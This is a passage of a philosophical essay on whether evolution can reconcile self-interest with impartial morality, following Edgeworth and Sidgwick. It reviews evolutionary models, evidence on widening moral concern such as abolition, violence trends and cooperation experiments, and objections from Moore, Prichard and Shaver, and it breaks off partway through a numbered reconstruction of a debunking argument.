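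Universal concern does better in some other models. According to Wang and Wu, Avataneo's 2026 working paper *The Evolutionary Success of Moral Universalism vs Moral Particularism* finds that evolution favours universalism when people are unlikely to deal with the same partner again, and particularism when they are likely to. That suggests universal rules should do better in a port than in a village. But universalism can fall far short of utilitarianism, because someone who gives every other person a tenth of the weight they give themselves also treats all others alike. Avataneo et al. (2025) found that evolution can sustain all five of the concerns that one psychological theory takes to underlie morality, which include loyalty to one's group as well as care and fairness.

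*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) tested this question in a simulated society of language-model agents, some selfish, some devoted to kin, some reciprocating and some cooperating with everyone. Universal cooperators did best when agents had difficulty telling each other's types apart, whereas Alger and Weibull's work suggests that selfish agents should do best under those conditions. Both results can hold because the simulated agents had reputations. Selfish agents were eventually identified and excluded, while universal cooperators never had to work out whom to help. When communication carried a penalty, reciprocating agents did best. The agents learned from human writing how selfish people behave and what usually happens to them, so some of the simulated society's morals may come from ours.

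### Imitation, approval and competition between groups

Culture can change values much faster than genes can, and people choose whom to copy. If they copy whoever is richest, culture works like natural selection with money in place of children. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025) models a population in which some people give weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do. When material success alone decides who gets copied, people without this concern always win, because they already maximise material success. Upbringing and the influence of peers can keep some moral people in the population indefinitely. This is close to what Mill hoped for from schools and public opinion, and it has the same limit, since approval can sustain whatever people happen to approve of. Many societies have approved of loyalty much more than of kindness to foreigners.

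When people copy those who do well, some concern for others may spread, provided they judge success over a long enough period. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of players who gradually adjusted how they treated each other. When both players accepted only changes that raised their own payoff, about 6 per cent of pairs ended up cooperating. When one of them instead tried to raise the total payoff, and to even out the two payoffs whenever they drifted apart, nearly all pairs cooperated, even though the other player was still selfish. This second way of learning spread through the population, but only if people changed their way of learning more slowly than their behaviour. If they switched as soon as somebody else seemed to be doing better, selfish learning spread instead. The successful learners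 also protected their own interests by insisting on roughly equal payoffs.

Darwin's argument works better for culture than for genes. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) compared neighbouring countries and found that about half of one per cent of genetic variation lay between the countries rather than within them. The figure was about 8 per cent for answers to a survey about values. This share corresponds to σ in the example of the two tribes, where it was 36 per cent. By the same arithmetic, genes for public spirit would spread only if each sacrifice gave the group some 200 times what the individual lost, while learned public spirit would need about 12 times. Immigrants bring their genes, but they and their children often adopt local customs, which keeps groups culturally different. Groups can also copy a successful neighbour's customs without anyone dying.

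Competition between groups usually produces concern that favours insiders. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) simulated groups in which people could be altruistic towards insiders, hostile to outsiders, both or neither. Neither trait did well by itself, but together they spread through war. A study by Ernst Fehr and others, described in UZH News' *Combination of group competition and repeated interactions promotes cooperation* (2024), found that neither repeated dealings nor competition between groups reliably sustained cooperation alone, but the two together often did. The strategies that evolved tended to be cooperative within the group and uncooperative with outsiders, and people in Papua New Guinea behaved the same way in a one-off experiment.

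Traditional ways of life seem to affect how people treat insiders and outsiders. In *Ancestral Livelihoods and Moral Universalism*, Le Rossignol and Lowes (2022) studied peoples who traditionally moved with their herds each season and depended heavily on their kin. Their descendants trust insiders much more than outsiders. The pattern is strongest in places prone to conflict and climate shocks, but it also appears among the children of migrants who left those places, which suggests that upbringing plays a part. In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, Enke found that societies with historically close-knit extended families tend to rely on loyalty and shame, while those with looser ones rely more on universal rules and guilt.

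### What would move λ towards 1

In all these models, selection can raise λ above zero, and most of them also limit how high it can go. Edgeworth put the limit at 1, but in Alger and Weibull's model it is σ. A population whose λ is above σ will drift back down.

Raising the ceiling for strangers is difficult, because σ measures how much more often people meet their own kind, and by definition people meet strangers with little selection. The best hope is arrangements that replace the missing assortativity. Courts, public records and money-back guarantees make cheats easier to avoid, so people can be generous to strangers at less risk. Peace and a secure food supply make helping less of a sacrifice, and free movement makes it harder for a group to close itself off. Buchanan and Powell, in their work on moral progress, similarly argue that physical insecurity, infectious disease, fierce competition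 between groups and a lack of institutions for peaceful cooperation are very unfavourable to inclusive morality. Blunden and Lane argue that more universal norms spread partly because they are useful. If that is right, a trading nation might gain wealth and imitators by treating foreigners as well as it treats its own citizens, and λ towards foreigners could rise without a war.

Such institutions often work by making decent conduct profitable, however, so people may deal fairly without caring about anyone else. They also do least where impartial morality requires the most concern. A court can protect a foreign merchant because he can sue, but hens and future people cannot sue, and they will never form a rival society that others might copy. For them, λ can rise only if people pass on concern through teaching and approval, even though it brings no advantage, and do so faster than imitation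 of the successful reduces it.

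## Has moral concern been widening?

Edgeworth's egoist is supposed to see which way society is evolving and profit by moving with it. This works only if morality is changing in a direction that people can predict. Many things have improved since 1877, but not every improvement is evidence of the change Edgeworth predicted. Concern becomes *wider* when more beings count for something, meaning that coefficients of sympathy that were zero become positive. It becomes *equal*, as utilitarianism requires, only when every coefficient reaches 1. Behaviour can also improve while concern stays the same, as when a shopkeeper stops cheating foreigners because inspectors have started to visit.

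### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) gave a reason to think that moral concern tends to widen. He accepted that natural selection first made people help their relatives and the partners who returned their favours. Once people could talk, he argued, they could ask one another to justify what they did. Suppose a woman takes nuts that another member of her tribe has gathered, and says that nobody may take hers. The others will ask what the difference is, and "it benefits me" will not satisfy them. If she says she deserves more nuts because she is a great warrior, then any equally good warrior deserves as many, and she will deserve fewer when her skill declines. So even a selfish person has to offer reasons that the rest of the group could accept.

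Singer thought that reasoning takes people further than they meant to go, and compared it to an escalator whose top is out of sight. People who cut notches in sticks to keep count had no idea that the same logic leads to square roots and irrational numbers. In ethics, someone may accept that his interests don't matter more than his neighbour's just because they are his. Singer held that it is then inconsistent to claim that his society's interests matter more than another society's just because it is his. He extended the argument to other species, and thought it stopped applying only to things that can't feel, such as mountains, because nothing we do matters to them.

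He offered some evidence that moral concern had widened. A Greek tombstone from the fifth century BC praises a man from Megara for killing seven enemies, and adds that he brought sorrow to nobody on earth. Plato later argued that Greeks should not enslave other Greeks or burn down their houses, though they could do both to foreigners. In 1944 the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, in a study of race in the United States, described how white Americans who argued about segregation kept having to appeal to principles that covered all human beings, because those were the only ones everybody shared.

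One difficulty is that the woman has to satisfy her tribe because its members can answer back, while foreigners usually aren't there to do so. Singer replies that a habit of reasoning doesn't stop when it is no longer useful. Another is that "every society should put its own members first" is already a general rule that any society can apply. Singer himself allowed special duties to one's children, provided other parents have the same duties to theirs.

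Singer treated rules of this kind like the rule that everyone should pursue his own interests. He argued that such a rule either expresses its holders' preference, which is one among many, or is a truth that holds whatever anyone prefers, and he could not see what sort of thing such a truth would be. But a nationalist can ask the same question about the principle that everyone's interests count equally. In the preface to the 2011 edition, Singer also wrote that he had become more open to objective truth in ethics, which makes it harder to dismiss a rival principle merely because its defenders say it is objectively true.

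Singer asked which principle a group should accept when its members reason together, and he treated what is rational for an individual to do as a separate question. So his argument supports Edgeworth only as a forecast of long-run progress, and he called the timing of that progress a chronicle of accidents. He also thought that equal concern for all human beings was only beginning to be accepted in argument and was still far from accepted in practice.

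### Concern that depends on conditions

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell explain the widening differently in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. They suggest that hostility to outsiders works like the armour of some water fleas, which grow spines and helmets only when they detect chemical traces of predators, because armour slows them down and takes energy to make. Hostility protected our ancestors when strangers brought raids or disease, but it was wasteful when strangers brought trade, marriage partners and allies. Selection would therefore have favoured people who could adjust their hostility to the signs of danger around them.

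On this account, an inclusive morality is a "luxury good", likely to become widespread and stable only where such dangers have receded. It can shrink again if the dangers return, or if enough people believe they have. False alarms are common because people probably evolved to be jumpy. Someone who mistook a dangerous stranger for a harmless one might die, while someone who made the opposite mistake lost only a chance to trade. Buchanan and Powell cite research suggesting that people readily blame a whole group for one member's violence but don't credit the group for one member's kindness.

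Leaders who benefit from hostility can exploit this. In Nazi Germany, a manual instructed schoolteachers to teach children the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. Before the Rwandan genocide, propagandists called Tutsis cockroaches. Buchanan and Powell see such language as indirect evidence of progress, since leaders would not need to persuade people that their victims were less than human if people did not already hesitate to harm human beings.

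The schoolteachers are a problem for Singer because they knew a universal rule and taught a restricted version of it. He could answer that he expected reason to spread only if nothing suppressed it, and the Nazis imprisoned and killed people who argued with them. But then his forecast depends on who holds power. Sauer (2019) objects that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to those who think human nature sets narrow limits to inclusion. If people become inclusive only in good conditions, inclusion fails in harsh ones, where it matters most.

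Good conditions do not bring equal concern for outsiders either. Buchanan and Powell say that favouritism towards one's own group varies much less with circumstances than hostility to outsiders does. They also think that, for most of history, peaceful dealings between groups depended more on self-interest than on regard for outsiders.

### Slavery and equality before the law

Abolition is the best historical evidence that moral concern has widened, because some people accepted losses for the sake of strangers. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and then spent decades trying to stop other countries' trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years. That estimate depends on assumptions about what the sugar colonies would otherwise have earned, but the navy also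 lost thousands of men. Britain's rivals gained from its withdrawal, so commercial self-interest does not easily explain the policy.

This concern was far from equal. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Abolition also did not end slavery. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

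Legal equality has gone backwards as well as forwards. Under an old French law, the state took the property of foreigners who died in France. Singer describes how the revolutionaries abolished this law in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood, how Napoleon's code soon limited the reform to citizens of countries that treated the French equally well, and how France removed that restriction in 1819. English law did not give foreigners the same inheritance rights as British subjects until 1870.

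Other reversals lasted much longer. Black men in Louisiana gained the vote after the American Civil War, and about 130,000 were registered in 1896. The state then adopted a new constitution with literacy and property tests, and by 1904 about 1,300 remained. Congress did not pass an effective remedy until 1965. The new German Empire confirmed the legal equality of Jews in 1871, but the Nazis took away their citizenship in 1935.

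Equal rights are different from equal concern. An English court can let a Frenchman inherit a house without requiring anyone to care whether he is happy. Foreign aid is a closer test of concern, because it transfers money from a country's voters to people who can't vote there. In 2024 the wealthy countries that report their aid to the OECD gave 0.33 per cent of their national income. Their aid fell by about 7 per cent in real terms from the year before, and the OECD expected a further drop in 2025.

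Edgeworth's formula gives a rough figure for this. If happiness is the logarithm of income and the recipient has a fiftieth of the donor's income, a dollar does fifty times as much for the recipient. A donor who declines to give the next dollar therefore values the recipient's happiness at less than a fiftieth of his own. If half the money were lost on the way, the weight would still be less than a twenty-fifth. This isn't a clean measure of sympathy, because many voters wrongly think that their governments give far more and some doubt that aid works at all, but it is far below the 1 that impartiality would require.

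### The dispute over violence

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over thousands of years. His firmest evidence is that the murder rate in western Europe fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about 1. He also pointed to the absence of war between the great powers since 1953. The Second World War killed more people than any other event on his list of atrocities, but it ranked ninth when he adjusted the deaths for world population.

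Adjusting the number of deaths for population size is right for an egoist, whose risk of dying depends on the death rate. It is less obviously right for a utilitarian, who considers a death just as bad however many other people are alive.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller replied in *Only the Dead* (2019) that deaths per head do not separate how often states fight from how deadly their wars become. He compared the number of times states used force with the number of pairs of states in a position to fight each other. By this measure, conflict became more frequent over much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and fell only after the Cold War ended. He also did not find that wars had become less likely to grow into very large ones.

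Very large wars are rare, so a long gap between them proves little. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and in 2018 he calculated that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as statistically convincing evidence of a change. More recent figures don't support Pinker's view. The Peace Research Institute Oslo reported in 2025 that 61 armed conflicts had involved at least one state in 2024, the most since 1946.

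Braumoeller's argument about war is stronger than Pinker's, but Pinker's case about murder holds up. Neither trend is direct evidence about moral concern. Pinker's explanations for the decline include states that punish killers and trade that makes a neighbour worth more alive than dead, either of which would restrain a complete egoist. He also counts Singer's escalator as a cause, but we can't tell from murder rates how much each cause contributed.

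### Cooperation among strangers

Experiments can measure how people treat strangers when nobody will punish them. In one common game, each of four players receives $10 and can put any amount into a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player who puts in a dollar gets back 50 cents, and the other three gain $1.50 between them. An egoist who will never meet the others again contributes nothing, while anyone with a coefficient of sympathy above one third, the same threshold as for Bloggs and his medicine, contributes everything.

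Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022), in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, collected 511 American studies that used games like this one between 1956 and 2017, with 63,342 participants. Cooperation rose slightly over the period, though many social scientists had expected it to fall because surveys and other records suggested that Americans were withdrawing from civic life. Cooperation tended to be higher a few years after periods when the country was wealthier and more urban and more people lived alone, but so many things change together over sixty years that these links are weak evidence about causes.

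The rise in cooperation was small. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, the date of a study explained about 2 per cent of the variation in cooperation. The fitted trend would take a group that cooperated 45 per cent of the time in 1956 to about 54 per cent in 2017. Whether players could talk to one another made more difference than this six-decade trend. The trend may also have stopped. One way of fitting the data shows a rise until 1999 and no change afterwards, while a more flexible curve shows no clear change in any period. Of the 660 groups of participants, 626 were college students.

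Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, repeated the analysis with 254 Chinese studies from 1999 to 2019 and found a larger rise in cooperation over a much shorter time. In surveys from the same decades, Chinese people reported declining trust in others, even as they cooperated more with strangers in the laboratory.

These results count against the idea that modern life makes people more selfish. But a player may contribute because he wants the others to do well, because he thinks it is the social norm, or because he expects the others to contribute and would feel stingy if he didn't. The games show better behaviour towards strangers, and possibly more concern for them, but the strangers were usually fellow students.

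### How equally people care

In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) came closer to measuring equality. In 2020 and early 2021, interviewers asked roughly 64,000 people in 60 countries to imagine dividing $1,000, scaled to local incomes, between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from the respondent's own country, and the other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. Interviewers also asked respondents to divide the money between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

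On average, people gave 37 per cent to the more distant person, where equal treatment would mean 50. About 27 per cent split the money equally, and 6 per cent always gave everything to the closer person. If happiness is logarithmic in money, someone who gives 37 per cent counts the distant person's happiness about three fifths as much as the closer person's. Country averages ranged from about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel to 46 per cent in Ethiopia.

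Three fifths is much higher than the foreign-aid figure, mainly because respondents could not keep any of the money, which was also imaginary. The survey therefore measures whether people care equally about *others*, which is only part of what Sidgwick's principle of benevolence requires.

Some findings fit badly with Singer's account. Half of the respondents had to say what would be morally right and the other half what they would do, and the two groups gave almost the same answers. Most people who favour a friend or a compatriot evidently think that they should. They don't hold an impartial conviction that they lack the courage to act on, so an argument for impartiality would have to change their view of what is right.

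Other findings fit badly with the idea that concern widens with wealth. People in richer countries were slightly less universalist on average, though this was due to how they divided money among compatriots. Buchanan and Powell can reply that they treated security as necessary but not sufficient, and that wealth isn't the same as security. Family structure seems to matter more than income. Enke had linked close-knit extended families to a morality of loyalty, and in the new survey, countries whose people descend from such families were less universalist than other countries at the same level of income.

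The survey took place once, so it can't show a trend. Younger people gave more to the distant person, with a gap of 4.7 percentage points between a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old. People may become less universalist as they age, in which case nothing has changed over time. If the whole gap is a difference between generations and it continues, the average will reach 50 per cent in about 165 years.

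Democracy may also play a part. People who had spent more of their lives under democratic government were more universalist than others in the same country, after allowing for age. Migrants from more democratic countries were also more universalist. This is better evidence than a comparison between countries, but Cappelen and colleagues reversed the answers of about 7 per cent of respondents, who seemed to have given them back to front. Without that correction, the evidence from people who had stayed in their own country is too uncertain to show an effect.

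In 2016 the psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues published the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which covers more kinds of being. Its thirty items include a relative, a foreigner, a murderer, a chimpanzee, a fish and a tree. People place each one in an inner circle of concern (3 points), an outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside altogether (0). High scorers said they were more willing to sacrifice themselves for others, including animals and people from other groups.

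Someone who puts all thirty on the fringes treats them all equally and scores 30. Someone who puts ten in the inner circle, ten in the outer circle and ten outside scores 50. So a higher score means more total concern, even if that concern is less equal. Kelly Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues used the scale in 36 countries and reported in 2023 that scores were lower where people trusted one another less, and where they thought their society was very unequal or falling apart. They found no link between scores and official measures of inequality. This fits Buchanan and Powell's claim that people react to the danger they perceive, but the scale is too recent to show whether concern has widened since Edgeworth's time.

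### What the Victorians expected

Of the Victorian forecasts, the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky's has held up best. In 1869, in a passage that Singer put at the front of his book, Lecky described a circle of benevolence that widens from the family to a class, a nation, a group of nations, all humanity, and finally animals. He claimed only that different ages share a tendency, not a standard. Abolition, international aid and laws against cruelty to animals all fit his description.

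The order in which concern has widened fits less well. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, eleven years before it abolished slavery in its colonies and almost half a century before foreigners could inherit there on equal terms. Animals are also the clearest case of concern widening while treatment got worse. In 1981 Singer believed that a momentous new stage was beginning, in which people would take animals' interests seriously. Since then campaigners have won bans on some of the most cramped cages. But farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten times as many as in 1961, and most of them are chickens that spend their lives packed in sheds. A utilitarian who counts animal suffering could reasonably conclude that the world has become worse overall.

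Spencer expected sympathy to grow as trade and contract displaced war, but he came to doubt it. In 1902, the year before he died, he published "Re-barbarization", an essay lamenting the return of military habits to Britain. Twelve years later the leading industrial nations, which were among one another's best customers, began a war that killed about nine million soldiers. Some of what he hoped for has happened inside rich countries, where people kill one another less often, have fewer children and live in greater comfort. His mistake was to assume that industry would bring peace by itself.

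Edgeworth's ranking of peoples and classes is a more troubling example, because he combined it with a sincere belief in universal happiness. New Zealand gave women the vote twelve years after he reprinted his defence of male privilege, and Britain gave women the vote on equal terms with men in 1928, two years after he died. Governments also acted on ideas like his about who should have children. From 1907, many American states passed laws under which doctors sterilised some 60,000 people whom officials judged unfit. Nazi Germany passed its own law in 1933 and sterilised about 400,000.

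Edgeworth did not cause any of this, and his own conclusions came with cautions. But an egoist of 1881 who accepted his account of where advanced opinion was heading would have learned to care less about the poor, women's claims and supposedly lower races. Educated people would have approved of him for perhaps fifty years, though his grandchildren would have been ashamed of him. Edgeworth had no way to measure people's capacity for happiness, so he ranked them according to the opinions of his own class and then mistook those opinions for the direction of evolution.

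People today also misjudge the direction of moral change, but they tend to see decline where the Victorian optimists, who had no long-running surveys to check their impressions against, saw progress. Axios' *Many people believe morality is declining* (2023) describes research by the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert, who asked Americans in January 2020 how kind, honest, nice and good people were in 2020, 2010 and 2000. Respondents said that morality was declining, whether they were young or old, liberal or conservative. Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at surveys that had asked people over many years to rate the morality of those around them at the time, and found that the ratings had hardly changed.

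### Planning a character around a forecast

To benefit from becoming more impartial, an egoist needs moral concern to widen among the people he deals with, soon enough for them to reward him while he is alive. Neither Singer's escalator nor Buchanan and Powell's theory gives him reason to expect this. Singer doesn't say when concern will widen, and Buchanan and Powell argue that the outcome depends on wars, epidemics, harvests and politicians.

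The earlier example of the man who becomes the first helper at 25 shows how confident an egoist would have to be that the share of helpers will keep rising. Suppose again that people judge character correctly four times in five, and that he can't change back. If the share rises by one percentage point a year until he is 65, he ends up 1.6 units ahead of an egoist for each meeting he has per year. If it rises for twenty years and then falls at the same rate, he ends up 3.2 units behind. Changing is therefore a good bet only if the chance of such a reversal is less than one in three.

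An egoist who waits until caring about others starts to benefit him, when he is nearly 42, ends up 3.3 units ahead if the share of helpers keeps rising and 1.5 behind if the rise reverses. The gamble is therefore worthwhile even if a reversal is somewhat more likely than not. Waiting also lets him see whether the rise was real. But if every egoist waits for others to go first, the share of helpers never starts to rise, unless parents and teachers raise people who care about others without calculating the benefit to themselves.

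Moral conditions often change within forty years. Black men in Louisiana had the vote for about thirty years before the state took it away. The Weimar Republic, which gave German women the vote and guaranteed religious minorities equal civil rights, lasted fourteen years. When Edgeworth published his first book in 1877, a 25-year-old German Jew could have looked at the law of 1871, the growth of trade and the opinions of educated people, and planned his life on the expectation that prejudice would decline. He would have been right until he was old, but his grandchildren would have had to flee Germany.

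## Would agreement between interest and morality settle what one ought to do?

Suppose that every premise Edgeworth needed were true. Bloggs can learn to care about strangers as much as he cares about himself, doing so makes him happier, and the people around him are reliably learning to do the same. He hands over the medicine gladly and is better off for it. Sidgwick's difficulty was that two principles that both seemed reasonable to him could require opposite acts. If they never did, that might settle which principle he ought to follow, or it might only mean that he no longer had to choose between them.

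If Edgeworth's reconciliation worked perfectly, Bloggs's motives would change and his conduct would be right by the principles of both self-interest and morality, but nobody would have shown which principle has authority. He would be like a clerk with two managers who doesn't know which of them is in charge. The clerk knows what to do as long as both give him the same orders, but he would be stuck if they disagreed.

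Sidgwick might have accepted mere agreement between interest and morality. The moral order he looked for, in which a just power rewards everyone who promotes the general happiness, would also have done no more than make the two agree, so it would be unfair to demand more of evolution. But evolution would have to make them agree for everyone, and a harmony reached in 2300 would not reconcile interest and duty for a soldier who died at his post in 1877.

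The agreement between interest and morality would also have to be maintained. If sympathy serves self-interest because of good schools and honest courts, somebody has to keep those institutions going. An eighty-year-old utilitarian has a reason to pay for a school whose pupils will grow up after his death, but an egoist of the same age has none unless the thought of the school closing would make his last years unhappy. Egoism and utilitarianism could therefore still conflict over whether to preserve the conditions under which they agree.

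### Origins, directions and standards

Before Edgeworth published his argument, Sidgwick had distinguished several meanings of "evolution" in the first issue of *Mind* (January 1876) and asked what each implied about right conduct.

The simplest meaning was that living things, along with their moral feelings, developed from earlier things that lacked such feelings. Sidgwick accepted this but thought that almost nothing followed from it. Competing moral principles all developed this way, so the fact that a principle developed cannot help us tell whether it is true. Nor is it a reason to distrust moral judgement in general, since all other human abilities developed the same way. People trust higher mathematics, for example, even though it developed later than conscience.

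Other writers meant progress. Auguste Comte found a direction in human history and told statesmen to help it along, but Sidgwick could find no clear reason in Comte's system why that direction was good. Darwin had proposed that the general good of a species consists in rearing the greatest number of individuals in full health and vigour. Sidgwick answered that great fertility would then outweigh the finest moral and intellectual gifts. If we call a more complex form of life "higher" because it is happier, then happiness is our standard, and complexity is at most a sign of it. That sign can mislead, because the division of labour that makes a society more complex can also leave each worker with a narrower and duller life. The experts also disagreed about where society was heading. Comte expected government to regulate more and more as society developed, while Spencer thought its proper business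 was to stop people interfering with one another and to enforce their contracts.

A defender of Edgeworth can accept nearly all of this. Edgeworth took the general happiness as the right end from Sidgwick, not from evolution. He used evolution only to tell the egoist what would serve his own interest, much as a forecast of rain gives me a motive to carry an umbrella without proving that rain is good. This reply is fair, but it does not answer everything in the essay. The disagreement between Comte and Spencer is as much a problem for using evolution as a forecast as for using it as a standard. Sidgwick also remarked that "even the most roseate optimism must admit" that the harmony between individual and universal well-being lies in the future.

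The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known public defender, made a blunter objection in a lecture at Oxford in 1893. He said that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do. The "fittest", he argued, are only those best suited to their conditions, and if the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens. Huxley concluded that ethical progress depends on fighting the natural process rather than imitating it.

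G. E. Moore, who had attended Sidgwick's lectures at Cambridge, gave the objection a general form in *Principia Ethica* (1903). We can know that one thing is more evolved than another and still sensibly ask whether it is better. So "better" does not mean "more evolved", and anyone who thinks evolution produces better things must argue for that separately. Moore thought Spencer had moved from "more evolved" to "better" without such an argument.

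Edgeworth mostly avoids this mistake because his standard is happiness, but he comes close to it when he treats a higher place in the "order of evolution" as evidence of a greater capacity for pleasure. The word "advanced" has the same ambiguity. If it means only "further along in the direction society is moving", then in a society growing crueller the advanced people are the cruel ones, and Edgeworth's egoist has a motive to become like them.

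### If the trend reversed

Suppose that Bloggs's town rewards kindness, and that he has therefore learned to care enough about Jones to give him the bottle. Ten years later the town turns against Jones's religion. Customers avoid shops that serve its members, and people who denounce them do well. Contempt for Jones now serves Bloggs's interests better than sympathy does, though Jones's illness hurts as much as it ever did. If Bloggs was able to cultivate sympathy, he may well be able to replace it with contempt.

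Edgeworth could reply that concern for others doesn't disappear when it stops being useful, just as the prisoner's affection for his cellmates didn't. If Bloggs has changed, he may go on serving Jones even if he loses his customers. This is an advantage of changing people's motives over merely making good conduct serve their interests. But it protects Jones only from those who have already changed. Bloggs's son will choose his own character in the new conditions, and by his father's reasoning he will choose contempt rather than sympathy.

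Egoism cannot be defended by pointing out that every moral theory's instructions vary with the facts. If the medicine turned out to be useless to Jones, a utilitarian would also tell Bloggs to keep it, since it would not help Jones. The change in the town takes away the egoist's reason to help Jones even though the medicine would still help him. In 1894 Huxley compared a civilised society to a garden, which lasts only while the gardener keeps out the plants that would naturally grow there. A gardener who values the garden has most reason to work when the weeds are spreading, but Edgeworth's egoist has least reason to work then, because he valued the garden for what his neighbours would give him in return for tending it.

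### Profit as the wrong kind of reason

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard thought that showing duty to be in our interest would not show that we ought to do it. If you doubt whether you ought to keep your promises, and somebody shows you that keeping them will make you happy, you will be more willing to keep them. But according to Prichard, you will still doubt whether you *ought* to. He asked his readers to imagine lying in bed, unwilling to get up, and then thinking of some large gain from getting up. That thought may get you out of bed, but it doesn't make you think that you have a duty to get up.

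Shaver (2022), in *The Decline of Egoism*, suggests that arguments of this kind explain why British philosophers largely stopped discussing egoism soon after Sidgwick, who had regarded it as undefeated. Shaver admits that this influence is hard to prove, and he thinks that several of Prichard's arguments fail. Prichard tended to assume that an egoist can tell us only how to get what we want. But an egoist can say that I ought to get out of bed even if I don't want to at the moment, because my life will go better if I do. And when Prichard says that self-interest has nothing to do with duty, an egoist can concede the word "duty" and ask instead what we have most reason to do.

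Shaver therefore isolates what he calls the grounds objection, which has two parts:

- There are reasons for action besides the fact that an action would best serve one's own interest. For example, it might relieve somebody else's pain, or one might have promised to do it.
- Sometimes one of these other facts is what makes an action right.

Shaver finds the clearest statement of this point in the Cambridge philosopher A. C. Ewing. Ewing supposed, for the sake of argument, that hurting others never brings the agent the greatest pleasure. He said that even then, this would plainly not be the main reason why hurting them is wrong.

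In the version of the medicine case in which Bloggs is a shopkeeper who would lose his customers by breaking his promise, the egoist and the utilitarian give him the same advice. But the egoist has to say that handing over the bottle is right because it keeps Bloggs's customers, while most people would say it is right because Jones is in pain or because Bloggs gave his word. The objection is that the egoist gives the wrong reason, and he cannot answer it by proving that duty and interest always coincide. That would show only that he picks out the right acts, not that he is correct about why they are right.

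The grounds objection does less damage to Edgeworth than to an egoist who behaves morally only out of self-interest. Edgeworth's convert hands over the medicine because he wants Jones to recover, which is close to the reason Prichard and Ewing thought he should act on. His mistake, if he made one, came earlier, when he decided to care about Jones because caring would make him happier. A man may take up the violin to impress somebody and come to love music, and his original motive doesn't make that love less real. So even if the objection succeeds, Edgeworth still has a method of producing impartial people, but the method doesn't justify impartial morality. Edgeworth could accept this, since he claimed only that the egoist has the power and the motive to change. But then he has not shown that the egoist was wrong about what he had reason to do.

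An egoist might complain that assuming there are unselfish reasons begs the question. Shaver answers that Prichard was arguing with people who offered to *vindicate* ordinary moral convictions by showing that morality is in our interest, and that these convictions include beliefs about why acts are right. An egoist who doesn't care about vindicating them still has to argue that most of us are mistaken to think that another person's pain is a reason to help. Shaver does not think Prichard's objection would move someone who simply denies that it is.

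Alison Hills has questioned whether moralists agree about even that much. Utilitarians think we should help people in need because helping increases happiness, while Kantians think we should because nobody could will a universal rule of not helping. Hills concludes that the agreement is superficial and that both sides should suspend judgement. Shaver replies that both sides think it would be bad if the person in need died, and that this is part of why one should help.

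Utilitarians have a similar problem. Prichard and his colleague W. D. Ross argued that Bloggs's promise gives him a reason simply because he made it, whether or not keeping it does any good. Shaver thinks utilitarians can answer this objection better than egoists can. They already accept that Jones's pain is a reason in itself, and it is more plausible that promises matter because of everyone's welfare than because of the promiser's.

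The grounds objection also leaves much of Sidgwick's problem unsolved. Shaver notes that someone who believes in two kinds of reason can accept that there are reasons besides self-interest. Bloggs would then know that Jones's pain counts, but would still have to decide whether it counts for more than his own.

### Weakening egoism instead of satisfying it

Settling the matter requires showing that one of the two principles lacks authority. Moore tried to do this by arguing that egoism contradicts itself. When an egoist calls a pleasure "my good", Moore said, he can only mean that his having it is good. But if it is good, other people ought to promote it too, which contradicts the egoist's claim that they ought to promote only their own good. As Sidgwick had seen, an egoist can avoid the contradiction by claiming only that each person ought to pursue his own happiness. Shaver reports that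 Moore's argument seems to have convinced few people.

A more recent attempt uses evolution. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that natural selection explains why egoism seems reasonable to us but not why impartial benevolence does, so only egoism loses its support. This is a debunking argument, which tries to remove the justification for a belief by showing that we would hold it whether or not it was true. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, traces the dualism to Sidgwick's reliance on rational intuition, which a debunking argument can check from outside.

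Davies (2015) and Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity*, both reconstruct the argument in six steps before criticising it.

1. *Natural selection favours useful attitudes, not true ones.* The American philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that if there are truths about value that don't depend on our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to them.
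2. *Selection has shaped much of ordinary morality.* Parents who wanted to kill their newborn children left few descendants. Darwin remarked that if human beings lived like hive bees, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters and would think it right. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that many of our moral convictions are unreliable for this reason.
3. *Selection explains belief in egoism.* Creatures that gave special weight to their own survival had more chances to breed and to look after their young.
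4. *Selection does not explain belief in universal benevolence.* Anyone who acted on this principle would give no extra weight to his own life or to his children's lives, and would tend to leave fewer descendants.
5. *Reason can explain it.* The ability to reason helps people to survive, and it comes as a package. People who can reason well enough to solve practical problems can also do advanced mathematics that is of no use for survival, and selection could not easily have given them one ability without the other. The same ability may let them grasp moral truths.
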